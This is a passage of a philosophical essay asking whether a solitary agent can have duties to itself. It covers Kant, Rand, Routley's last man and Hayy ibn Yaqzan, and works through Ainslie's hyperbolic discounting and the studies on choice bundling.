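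Singer accepted the conclusion. He thought that when people say "I owe it to myself to take a holiday", they mean that taking one isn't wrong and that not taking one would be foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain why people never talk, even loosely, about having rights against themselves. If "duty to myself" is a figure of speech, "right against myself" should work equally well as one. It also seems wrong, and not just foolish, to risk a terrible injury for a minor thrill, and Singer would have to say that we are mistaking foolishness for wrongdoing.

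If he is right, a sole sentient being can't wrong itself. It might still act wrongly, because some duties may not be owed to anyone. In *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, Muñoz mentions one such duty, the utilitarian duty to cheer oneself up. Utilitarians think happiness is worth increasing no matter whose it is, so on their view a sole sentient being that made itself miserable for no reason would be doing wrong, even though it would have no complaint against itself.

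### Duties that nobody can cancel

Kant knew about the puzzle and still believed in duties to oneself. His followers usually reply to Singer by distinguishing duties that other people can enforce, such as paying a debt, from duties to care about something for the right reasons, such as loving one's neighbour. Your neighbour can't release you from the duty to love him the way a creditor can cancel a debt, because he can't stop mattering. If duties to oneself are like that duty, nobody can cancel them.

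Kant held that duties to oneself have nothing to do with one's own happiness. In his lectures, he says that a drunkard deserves disapproval even if he harms nobody else and is too robust to harm himself by drinking. A castaway could therefore breach a duty to himself by getting drunk.

Timmermann explains why such conduct is wrong by reading Kant's test of universal law as covering times as well as people. Just as a man who makes a false promise exempts himself from a rule he wants others to follow, a smoker exempts the present moment from a rule he wants to follow at other times. The pleasure of one cigarette may outweigh its tiny risk, but he can't will that he should reason this way every time, because he would destroy his health and lose more pleasure than he gained.

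A solitary agent could apply this test. But the smoker's mistake looks like imprudence, and Kant wanted more than that. He also thought we have a duty to develop our talents, because a rational being must want abilities that serve all sorts of purposes. A being with few purposes, however, might be content with few abilities for the rest of its life.

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks each of us has a duty to promote our own well-being and can't waive it, which is closer to common sense. She argues that people often reject duties to oneself because they wrongly think of every duty as something like a promise. On her view, a solitary agent could easily do wrong, because any careless damage to its health might count.

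Muñoz objects that a duty nobody may enforce is more like moral advice. Nobody can demand that you love your neighbour from the right motive, the way I can demand money you owe me. Timmermann gives the defenders a better answer, which is that other people can't cancel everything we owe them. If you gave me permission to enslave you, it would still be wrong to do it. Muñoz similarly thinks I would wrong you by killing or torturing you for fun even if you consented, and he suggests we may owe ourselves the same restraint. If so, a sole sentient being that tortured itself for fun would wrong itself. He admits he can't explain why some duties are too important to waive.

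Paul Schofield thinks that you owe something to someone who can legitimately demand it from you, and that you can make demands on yourself from different points in your life. If a young smoker will have lung cancer in thirty years, his older self could demand that he stop. The young man can't waive this demand, because he doesn't yet have his older self's perspective. This explanation would also apply to an agent that had always been alone, since it requires only one person with a future.

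But the view seems to forbid too much. Muñoz imagines having crooked wisdom teeth taken out. He will be groggy and uncomfortable in the dentist's chair, but the operation will spare him worse pain later. Surely he doesn't wrong his future self by booking the appointment. Yet if he can't consent now on that future self's behalf, he seems to wrong him, just as a surgeon would wrong an unwilling patient.

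Kanygina raises a different difficulty, which is that a person's later demands depend partly on who he becomes, and his present choices help determine that. Suppose a young castaway throws his books into the sea and becomes a man who cares only about fishing. The reader he might have been never exists to complain, and the fisherman doesn't mind. Schofield could reply that certain demands are legitimate whatever the later person cares about. But then a principle about how to treat people explains why the castaway did wrong, and the later person's imagined demand adds nothing to the explanation.

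### Bound until one lets oneself go

Muñoz himself rejects the premise that no one can release himself from an obligation. Hobbes had defended a similar premise when he argued that a sovereign can't be subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law he dislikes and "he is free, that can be free when he will." Muñoz answers, following the philosopher G. A. Cohen, that a law binds the sovereign until he repeals it, just as a loose rope binds a man until he shakes it off.

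Muñoz puts Hobbes's principle in symbols, with ◊ for "it is permissible that":

◊◊p → ◊p

The principle that an act is already permissible if it is permissible to make it so is false in ordinary cases. Muñoz may ask his neighbour Carol for permission to ride her bicycle, and if she agrees he may ride it. It doesn't follow that he may ride it without asking. So someone can have a duty now and also have the power to cancel it.

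This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but it leaves the duty with very little effect. If I owe it to myself not to hit my own head, my decision to hit it anyway seems to count as consent, so the duty disappears just when I would have broken it. Muñoz accepts that such a duty gives me no reason to comply. He thinks the same can be true of duties to other people. Suppose he has promised to drive a friend home from the airport, and knows that the friend would gladly find another way home if asked. He shouldn't leave the friend waiting, but the promise gives him no reason to drive there instead of phoning to ask.

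Muñoz has to phone his friend before he stays at home, which gives the friend some protection. A sole sentient being has no one else whose consent it needs. If each of its choices counts as consent, it can never break a duty to itself, and Schofield asks why we should call that a duty at all.

Kanygina answers that not every choice counts as consent. We can usually release other people from duties to us without giving a reason, but she thinks this doesn't show that we can release ourselves so easily. A decision to release ourselves has to respect our own autonomy, and a weak-willed, careless or confused decision doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her example of Linda, a diabetic who craves a cake. Linda knows the risks, tells herself that a piece or two can't hurt, and feels guilty afterwards, which Kanygina thinks is appropriate.

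Similarly, a drunken patient's signature doesn't give a surgeon valid consent. But the surgeon is sober and can be blamed for taking advantage of the patient, whereas Linda, when she eats the cake, is both the one who takes advantage and the one whose judgement is poor. If her judgement is too poor for her to consent, it might also be too poor for her to be at fault. Kanygina allows that it sometimes is. In other cases, she thinks, a person is clear-headed enough to be at fault without having made a decision that deserves respect. Many ordinary lapses seem to be like this, so on her view a solitary agent can wrong itself, though only in a fairly narrow range of cases.

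Kanygina's view that we owe ourselves respect and care also depends on a claim James would reject, that persons have value in themselves. According to James, a being in a moral solitude would have that value only if it felt that it did. Singer's paradox doesn't rule out duties to oneself, but solving it doesn't show that there are any.

### Kant's claim that there would be no duties at all

Kant thought he could show that there are. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that if there were no duties to oneself there would be "no duties whatsoever", not even to other people. His reasoning is roughly this:

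1. I am under an obligation only because of a law that my own reason gives me.
2. So whenever I have an obligation to someone else, I am also binding myself.
3. So every duty to others involves a duty to myself.
4. So if I had no duties to myself, I would have no duties to anyone.

Singer called this a "blatant non-sequitur", and Timmermann admits that it is obscure and rejects several ways of reading it. Kant can't just mean that my duties are mine, because that doesn't make them duties to myself, just as my actions aren't selfish merely because they are mine. Kant also can't mean only that self-discipline helps people keep their promises, because then we would owe the self-discipline to the people we made the promises to.

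On Timmermann's preferred reading, a duty is owed to whoever makes the law. My reason makes the moral law, so I owe every duty to my rational self, as well as to anyone else it concerns. Suppose a shopkeeper gives the right change only because cheating would be bad for business. His customer has no complaint, because she was entitled to the money but not to an honest motive. Timmermann thinks the shopkeeper owes that motive to himself. This also suggests an answer to the puzzle about release, because the self that makes the law is not quite the self that has to obey it, and a person's appetites can't cancel a duty that reason imposes.

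The assumption that we owe a duty to whoever makes the law is doubtful. Parliament makes the law that drivers must stop at crossings, but a driver who speeds through one wrongs the pedestrian he nearly hits, not Parliament. Similarly, when I promise to mend your fence, I bind myself, but I owe the work to you. So Kant's first two steps could be true even if the third is false.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that a sole sentient being would have any duties. It starts from duties to others and holds that each includes a duty to oneself to do one's duty from the right motive. A being with no duties to others would have this duty to itself only if it had some other duty, and the argument doesn't provide one. Timmermann himself says that the argument would at best establish this inner side of duty, and that it assumes we have moral duties to others. He looks elsewhere for a particular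 duty to oneself, and his best example is the duty not to be servile, which a person breaches by laughing along at his own deepest convictions to please others. This does seem worse than imprudent, but a person who is alone can't do it.

### Hayy and the seeds

Most imaginary castaways have other living things around them. In *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, a story by the twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufayl, a boy called Hayy grows up on an island without people. A doe feeds and protects him. She dies when he is about seven, and he cuts her open to find out what has gone wrong. Soon afterwards he watches one raven kill another and bury it. He thinks the raven did well to bury its companion but did wrong to kill it.

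Over the following decades, Hayy works out a good deal of physics and astronomy and concludes that there is a God. He also works out how to live. He waters plants that are drying up and moves whatever is blocking their light. He pulls thorns out of animals and rescues them from predators. His reasoning about food goes roughly like this:

1. God made each plant and animal to reach its own full development.
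2. Eating one prevents this, and so opposes what God intended.
3. If he ate nothing he would die, which would oppose God's intention even more, because he is a higher kind of creature.
4. So he should eat no more than he needs, and choose the food whose loss does least harm.

He therefore prefers ripe fruit and leaves the seeds where they can grow. If there isn't enough fruit, he may eat animals or eggs, but only of the most common kinds, and he must not wipe out a species.

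If Hayy's reasoning is sound, an agent without human company can do wrong by pulling up a sapling for fun. But Hayy seems to owe this duty to God rather than to the sapling, in which case he doesn't believe that he is alone. James would agree that a God who demanded care for saplings would create an obligation to look after them. Without a God, Hayy would need another reason to think that it matters whether a sapling grows up. Water is good for the sapling, whatever anyone intended, in the sense that it helps the sapling grow. But this doesn't show that neglecting the sapling wrongs it, since nobody wrongs a ship by letting it rust, even though rust-proofing is good for the ship in a similar sense.

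The story is weak evidence about how an agent in complete solitude would think, because Hayy had a social life before he had any theories about plants. He learned to call like the deer, and he loved the doe and looked after her when she grew old and weak. Ibn Tufayl also chose where Hayy's reasoning would lead. Towards the end, Hayy gives up caring for plants and animals because it distracts him from contemplating God, so he becomes more like Aristotle's gods.

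### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, imagined a man who had survived "the collapse of the world system". Before he dies, this last man sets about destroying every living thing, animal or plant, as far as he can. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, explains that Routley was attacking a principle he found at the heart of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish as long as they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. The argument is:

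1. If that principle is correct, the last man may do what he does.
2. He may not.
3. So the principle is not correct.

The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth* reports Routley's view that it is hard to explain what the man does wrong using traditional ethical theories. It is much easier if he kills animals, because anyone who thinks that animal suffering matters can condemn him for causing it, so Routley added that he might kill painlessly. Even then, classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, can object that the animals would have gone on enjoying their lives, though they would have to approve of the killing if those lives were mostly miserable. James can object too, if the animals want anything that death prevents them from getting.

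Kant held that we have no duties to animals, but that cruelty to them breaches a duty to ourselves because it dulls a sympathy that helps us treat people well. This reason hardly applies to the last man, who will never meet another person, so it makes no difference to anyone if his sympathy fades. A follower of Kant could say that sympathy is worth keeping for its own sake, which would probably be a better view than Kant's.

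Suppose that all the animals have died, and the last man arranges for the one remaining forest to burn down after his death. He is the only sentient being left, so he is in what James calls a moral solitude. If he feels that burning the forest is good, James has to say that it is good.

G. E. Moore would have disagreed, at least in 1903. In *Principia Ethica* he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other simply a heap of filth. He thought it was better for the beautiful one to exist. James had asked almost the same question twelve years earlier, about two worlds of mere matter, and had expected the opposite answer. By 1912 Moore had changed his mind and thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some feeling. We can't easily tell how far to trust our reaction to his example, because we have to picture the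 heap of filth to judge it, and the picture itself disgusts us.

The philosopher Stanley Benn used great works of art as his example instead. He said that if everyone were going to die next Christmas Day, people who cared about art would find it an additional cause for regret if the masterpieces perished at the same time. That seems true, but these people are alive when they feel the regret, and their regret may show only that they love the art. Robert Elliot suggested in 1978 that this kind of concern could be enough to condemn the destruction. Some utilitarians think what matters is whether people get what they want, even if they never find out. On this view, if Routley wanted there to be forests of mountain ash in 2078, that would be a reason to value them, even if he was dead by then.

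The last man might therefore act wrongly by burning a forest that earlier people had wanted to last. But as Lamb points out, the verdict then depends on what people happen to want, and his own wish to see the forest destroyed would also count. A sole sentient being with no predecessors would have only its own wishes to consider.

Perhaps we condemn the last man because he seems spiteful. Routley tried to rule out this explanation with another case, in which radiation has left a large population unable to have children. These last people humanely kill all the wild animals and replace the forests with plantations, partly to keep from brooding about dying out. Routley thought they also behave badly. They probably do, but their conduct seems less obviously wrong than the last man's, which suggests that his motive explains part of our reaction to him.

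The table shows whether each view gives a reason to condemn what the last man does.

| View | He kills animals painfully | He kills animals painlessly | He destroys plants after all the animals have died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm to people matters | No | No | No |
| Classical utilitarianism | Yes | Yes, if their lives were worth living | No |
| James | Yes | Yes, if they wanted something that death prevents | No, unless he feels it is bad |
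| Kant | Yes, as a breach of duty to himself | Perhaps, if it is wanton | Yes, if they are beautiful and he destroys them wantonly |
| Moore in 1903 | Yes | Yes, if it leaves the world worse | Yes, if it leaves the world uglier |
| Routley | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People can condemn him for burning the forest without saying that he wrongs the trees. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey pointed out that if the last person in the universe had a duty to preserve a great painting, it would not be a duty *to* the painting. Breaking that duty would have no victim. Someone with a social conception of morality will reply that a wrong without a victim can't be a moral wrong. But that reply settles the matter by definition, which Kanygina objects to. Richard and Val Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object to definitions that limit morality to humans for much the same reason.

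Don Mannison, a critic of Routley's, asked what anyone could say to a person who didn't feel that the last man was doing wrong. If the forest is worth keeping whether or not anyone wants it, that person is mistaken, and James's solitary thinker could be mistaken too. But people who share Routley's reaction can't prove that the forest has such worth by reporting their reaction.

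## What rules would a solitary agent need for its own sake?

The novelist Ayn Rand thought a castaway would need morality to stay alive. In a speech near the end of her *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), the hero attacks people who think that morality is social and that a man on a desert island could do without it. He replies that "it is on a desert island that he would need it most", because nobody else is there to bear the consequences of his mistakes. If the man tells himself that a rock is a house, or eats his seed and expects a harvest, he will die.

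### Rand's argument from survival

Rand set out her reasoning in *The Objectivist Ethics* (1964), which began as a lecture. By morality she means a code of values that guides a person's choices, so hers is a wide conception, and she asks why anyone needs such a code. Her answer has five main steps:

1. A value is something one acts to gain or keep, so only a being that can gain or lose something has values.
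2. Only living things can. Whether they go on existing depends on what they do, whereas matter goes on existing whatever happens.
3. So a living thing's own life is its ultimate value, and whatever furthers that life is good for it.
4. Plants and animals pursue what they need automatically. Human beings have to find out what they need by reasoning, and they can choose not to reason.
5. So a human being ought to think, and to act on his own judgement.

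None of this mentions other people, so it applies to a castaway as much as to anyone.

Rand supports the second step by imagining an immortal robot that nothing can damage or change. Nothing could be good or bad for it, she says, so it could have no values. But her robot is immune to all change, not just death, and a being that merely can't die can apparently still have something to lose. Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand could be indestructible and still lose count, and it would then have failed at something it was trying to do.

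In his *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, Huemer objects to the first step of Rand's argument. She assumes that whatever is valuable is valuable *to* someone, which is just what believers in absolute value deny. Moore, for example, held in 1903 that a beautiful world would have value even if nobody ever saw it.

The best-known critic is the political philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1971 article "On the Randian Argument" set off a series of replies, according to the Ayn Rand Society's blog, Check Your Premises. One of his objections to the third step is that even if only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that life is itself a value, let alone the highest one. He argues that Rand hasn't explained why someone couldn't rationally prefer to die and have no values at all.

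Rand's followers often reply that morality starts from a choice to live, and Rand did write that only someone who wants to live wants to be moral. If so, a castaway who doesn't want to live breaks no rule by lying down on the beach to die, and Rand's code is less objective than she claimed. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, calls this the problem of subjectivity and judges four attempted solutions unsatisfactory. Moen thinks life may be the right standard for practical reasoning without being the purpose of everything we value.

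Nozick also asked why a person shouldn't survive as a parasite. Not everybody could live off other people's thinking, but some could, perhaps for their whole lives. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, replies that parasites defeat themselves. They have to deceive their hosts, which makes the hosts less able to support them. They also have to ignore objections to what they do, so they end up choosing things that are bad by their own standards. This is too optimistic, because a rich uncle can keep an idle nephew for fifty years and hardly notice the expense, and the nephew may not be violating any standards of his own.

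Other defenders say that Rand never meant bare survival. Roderick Long's *Biology and Interests* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes two readings of Rand, one in which a certain way of living is the means to survival and another in which that way of living is itself the goal. On the second reading, which Douglas Rasmussen also prefers, the nephew fails even if he lives to ninety, because he isn't living as a rational being should. This answers the objection about the parasite, but these defenders now need some other account of how a rational being should live, because the facts about plants and animals that Rand relied on are facts about survival.

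Nozick's parasite can't exist on a desert island because there is nobody to live off, so Rand is right that thinking for oneself matters more there than in a city. But her argument doesn't show that a castaway has to be rational about everything. Crusoe has to be right about barley and goats, but he could be wrong about the planets all his life without coming to harm.

The claim that remains is that a castaway had better face facts and plan ahead if he wants to live, and Hume could have accepted that conditional. A man may think clearly in November about the seed he needs for planting, know in February exactly what will happen if he eats it, and still eat it, though Rand tends to treat such a man as someone who has refused to think.

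### Fifty now or eighty tomorrow

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has offered an explanation of how this can happen. Since the 1970s he has argued that people and other animals discount future rewards in a way that makes their preferences change as a reward gets closer. In the simplest version,

value = amount/(1 + delay in days).

Suppose an agent values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days. (The general formula multiplies the delay by a number that measures impatience. Here that number is 1, which makes the agent very impatient.) If the agent can have 50 units of food now or 80 tomorrow, it takes the 50, because the 80 is worth only 80/2 = 40 to it. If it considers the same choice five days ahead, the smaller reward is worth 50/6 = 8.3 and the larger one 80/7 = 11.4, so it prefers to wait. Its preference will reverse about 16 hours before the smaller reward arrives,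 although it will have learned nothing new.

Such an agent will make good plans and then abandon them. It might do better if it treated the choice as one of a series. Imagine five choices of this kind, two days apart, with the first one now. If the agent takes the smaller reward every time, the series is worth

50 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9) = 89.4.

If it waits every time, the series is worth

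80 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/10) = 91.3.

So an agent that decides all five together will wait. The smaller reward is worth 10 more in the first choice, but the larger one is worth more in the other four, by 3.3, 3.3, 2.9 and 2.4, or about 12 in total. With only four choices, the smaller rewards are still worth slightly more in total.

| Choices in the series | Value of always taking 50 | Value of always waiting for 80 |
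|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| 10 | 106.7 | 117.2 |

Ainslie calls this bundling, and a personal rule is one way to do it. Crusoe followed such a rule when he found a few ears of barley growing by his camp. He saved the grain for sowing and didn't let himself eat any until the fourth year.

The agent also has a third option, which is to take the 50 today and wait on every later occasion. This is worth 101.3, more than either policy. Taking the 50 "just this once" is always the best option if the agent can believe that it will wait in future, but its own record gives it reason to doubt that. If it has said "just this once" repeatedly over the past month, it has good evidence that it will say so again. Today's choice then matters for more than today's food, because it helps the agent predict whether it will get the larger rewards later.

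The fewer choices there are in the series, the more closely they have to be linked for the agent to keep its rule. Suppose that after today it will either keep the rule every time or break it every time. With five choices in the series, it will hold out today only if it thinks that giving in would reduce its chance of keeping the rule later by at least 84 percentage points. With ten choices, 49 points would be enough. An agent that expects to die soon therefore has little reason to keep a rule.

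### Lapses, and something like guilt

Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, make the same point with a smoker who badly wants a cigarette. If she became certain that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she did now, resisting would seem pointless. If she were certain that she would never smoke again after today, one last cigarette would seem harmless. They think she would smoke in both cases. Ainslie's formula gives the same result, since the 50 is worth 10 more than the 80 whenever the future is already settled.

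In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012), Ainslie treats self-control as self-prediction, without a separate faculty of will. An agent's expectation that it will keep or break its rule gives it a reason to do so. Two agents with the same available rewards and the same impatience could therefore behave quite differently. This makes the theory hard to test, but it fits the way people's resolutions tend to last for years or fail within days.

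One lapse can lead to much worse ones. Someone who has given up drinking, for example, may have one drink, lose confidence and go on to drink heavily, which addiction researchers call the abstinence violation effect. Wang and Monterosso describe an attempt to model this effect with two people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When researchers falsely told players who had been cooperating that their partner had defected once, cooperation took many rounds to recover. When they falsely told players who had been defecting that their partner had cooperated, the effect lasted only one round. Trust in oneself may also be easier to lose than to regain, although the experiment tested trust in someone else.

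This suggests how an agent could feel something like guilt without having met anyone. Suppose it eats a handful of seed. The handful hardly matters to next year's harvest, but the agent now has less reason to believe that there will be a harvest. In the five-choice example, the four later rewards are worth 51.3 to the agent if it trusts itself to wait, but only 39.4 if it expects to give in each time. It would feel worse than the loss of a handful could explain, and it would feel bad about its own conduct rather than its luck.

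The agent now trusts itself somewhat less. That is more than Wedgwood's "recognition of a mistake", because a mistake about berries doesn't make the agent doubt itself. It is less than guilt as Joyce understands it, because the agent need not think that it deserves to suffer.

### Do people wait longer when they bundle?

*Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) is the largest test of the basic effect, with 252 American adults making hypothetical choices online. In one condition, participants chose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and the program adjusted the delay until the two options seemed about equally good. In the other conditions, one choice determined three or nine payments spaced over time. The totals stayed at $500 and $1,000, so participants weren't just being more patient about larger sums.

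With a single payment, participants were willing to wait about 266 days. With three payments they would wait 443 days for each, and with nine, 715 days. These are averages on a logarithmic scale, excluding 30 people who failed checks such as whether they preferred $1,000 now to $500 now. Ainslie's formula predicted the size of the effect fairly well on average, but results varied too much between individuals to confirm a close match.

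In this experiment, however, the researchers grouped the payments together. A castaway has to do that himself, and nothing stops him from undoing it. *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, 2011) came closer to his situation. In that study, 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town made four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller amount of real money soon and a larger amount later. Some chose freely each time, and some had to stick with their first choice. The rest also chose freely, but the researchers encouraged them to think of each choice as part of the series, only by suggesting that people often keep choosing what they chose at first.

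The smokers chose the larger amount more often both when the researchers forced them to bundle and when they only suggested it. The non-smokers showed no such increase in either case, perhaps because they already thought about such choices as a series. This gives Ainslie some support, but the 30 smokers were divided among three conditions, with only about ten in each. When Kirby and Guastello suggested bundling to other participants, it had an effect for food, but the effect for money was not statistically significant. A 2019 review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, identified four bundling experiments, three of which found an effect.

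Thinking about later choices can also make people less patient. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free film rental and let them choose between highbrow films, which might do them good, and lowbrow ones, which were more fun. Of those who expected only one rental, 57.5 per cent chose a lowbrow film, compared with 80 per cent of those who expected another the following week. Khan and Dhar think the students who expected a second rental assumed they would choose a highbrow film next time. In a separate experiment, people were too optimistic when they made predictions of this kind.

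The two sets of results are consistent if what matters is whether people think today's choice predicts the next one. The smokers in Cape Town had heard that it probably would. The students thought they could have their 50 this week and start waiting for the 80s afterwards.

Khan and Dhar also found that the prospect of a later choice worked by reducing the guilt people expected to feel. So people can anticipate guilt about watching a silly film, which wrongs nobody. But the participants were students who may have learned this guilt from parents and teachers, so the finding isn't evidence that a never-social agent would feel it. Rats choose more patiently when researchers bundle their rewards, which shows that the effect of bundling doesn't require language, but no one has shown that rats make rules for themselves.

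### A second glass of wine

Suppose Ainslie's agent has a rule and can now take the 50. Keeping the rule means acting against its current preference, unless it thinks that everything depends on this one choice. Can that be rational? Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, discusses someone who likes to drink wine with dinner and work afterwards. Two glasses would spoil the work, so he adopts a policy of one. Every evening, when the bottle comes round, he briefly thinks that two would be better just this once.

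Many philosophers and economists would say that a rational person acts on his ranking of the options at the time, which would mean drinking the second glass. Bratman gives two reasons to think otherwise. The first is that the person's policy represents what he really stands for better than his wish for a second glass does. The policy organises his life over months and connects what he does today with what he did last week, whereas the wish lasts a few minutes and organises nothing.

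The second reason is that plans are useful only if we don't reopen them all the time. This creates a presumption in favour of sticking to a plan, but Bratman admits that a contrary preference normally overrides it. Someone who stuck to a policy merely because he had adopted it would be guilty of what Bratman calls policy worship. The wine case is different because the drinker knows he will regret the second glass if he drinks it and will be glad tomorrow if he refuses it. Since he cares how he will see things then, his present preference no longer overrides the plan.

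Regret is a useful but fallible test. A miser may regret every coin he spends, even on food, but that doesn't show that he should have gone hungry. The castaway would have to decide which of his later attitudes to trust without anyone else's advice. Stability is also a fallible test, since a bad policy can organise a life as thoroughly as a good one.

Some writers describe a personal rule as a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman objects that the earlier self will be gone by the time the later one acts, so it can't respond if the later one cheats. He prefers to compare a planner to people acting together. This evening's self fills in details that this morning's self left open, and each relies on the other, as two people do when they paint a house. Ainslie's account doesn't need a literal bargain, because it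 requires only that the agent forecast its later choices and care about the forecast now.

Bratman says his comparison is only an analogy, because one person is doing all the acting. But it shows that an agent that had never been social could have some practice at coordination. It would know what it is like to rely on a plan it made earlier, and to find that it had left the work half done.

### The old man and the stranger

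Derek Parfit took the comparison between future selves and other people further. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which weaken over time. He described a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer greatly in fifty years. The boy regards his older self roughly as he might regard a stranger. Parfit thought we should therefore regard great imprudence as morally wrong, because the person it hurts is in some ways like another person.

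Nagel had used the same parallel to argue from prudence to altruism, and Parfit uses it to argue that morality covers imprudence. Schofield's view that an older self can make demands on a younger one is similar. If Parfit is right, a sole sentient being with a long life ahead of it should consider its future selves much as it would other people.

Parfit's comparison is most convincing over decades, but most of a castaway's temptations concern tomorrow or next spring. The man who eats his seed in February and the man who goes hungry in April share nearly all their memories and plans, so the hungry man is hardly a stranger. An amoralist could also reverse the comparison, as he could Nagel's, and conclude that he has *less* reason to look after his old age than he thought. Parfit accepted that it may not be irrational to care less about a future self to whom one is less closely connected.

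### Are these rules moral?

Curry and colleagues, in their study of 60 societies, wrote that people who act alone need nothing beyond their own preferences. Ainslie's agent is a counterexample. It prefers the 80 on Monday but the 50 on Saturday, when the food is in front of it. Because these preferences conflict, the agent needs some standard for choosing between them.

The rules a solitary agent adopts resemble moral rules in several ways. They restrain what it wants now. Each rule covers a whole class of actions, so breaking it once matters beyond that one action, and the agent will be tempted to treat today as an exception. Like the prohibitions in Joyce's account, the rules leave the agent less room to argue with itself.

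A solitary agent that goes without something benefits from its own restraint, whereas a hungry man who leaves his neighbour's barley alone may get nothing in return.

An agent whose preferences never reversed wouldn't need personal rules. Suppose the value of a reward halves with each day of delay. The agent prefers 50 now to 80 tomorrow, by 50 to 40, and five days ahead it still prefers the 50, by 1.56 to 1.25. Bundling a series of these choices makes no difference, because every pair favours the smaller reward in the same proportion. A more patient agent, for whom value falls by only a tenth each day, would wait for the 80 every time without effort. Neither agent has a change of preference to guard against. But if a neighbour arrived, a rule against robbing him would matter just as much with these agents as with Ainslie's.

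Personal rules can also serve any purpose. A castaway who had resolved to kill the next visitor might need such a rule to keep himself from relenting when the visitor came. So if personal rules count as moral on the wide conception, it must be because of their purpose, while on the social conception they are only prudence.

An agent that has always been alone, has to find its own food, and discounts the future as Ainslie describes would need:

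- foresight, because it can't save seed for a spring it doesn't expect;
- stable standards, so that it can tell a lapse from a change of plan and finish things that take longer than its moods last;
- self-control, which in its case means mostly clear rules and a good record of keeping them;
- honesty with itself, because it is the only witness to its own conduct, and a rule stops working if it can always find an excuse.

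It would not need:

- promises, since there is no one to rely on its word or to release it;
- property, since a fence that keeps goats out of the barley will do the job without anyone's recognising whose barley it is;
- blame by others, which helps many people to keep their resolutions, but which hunger can partly replace.
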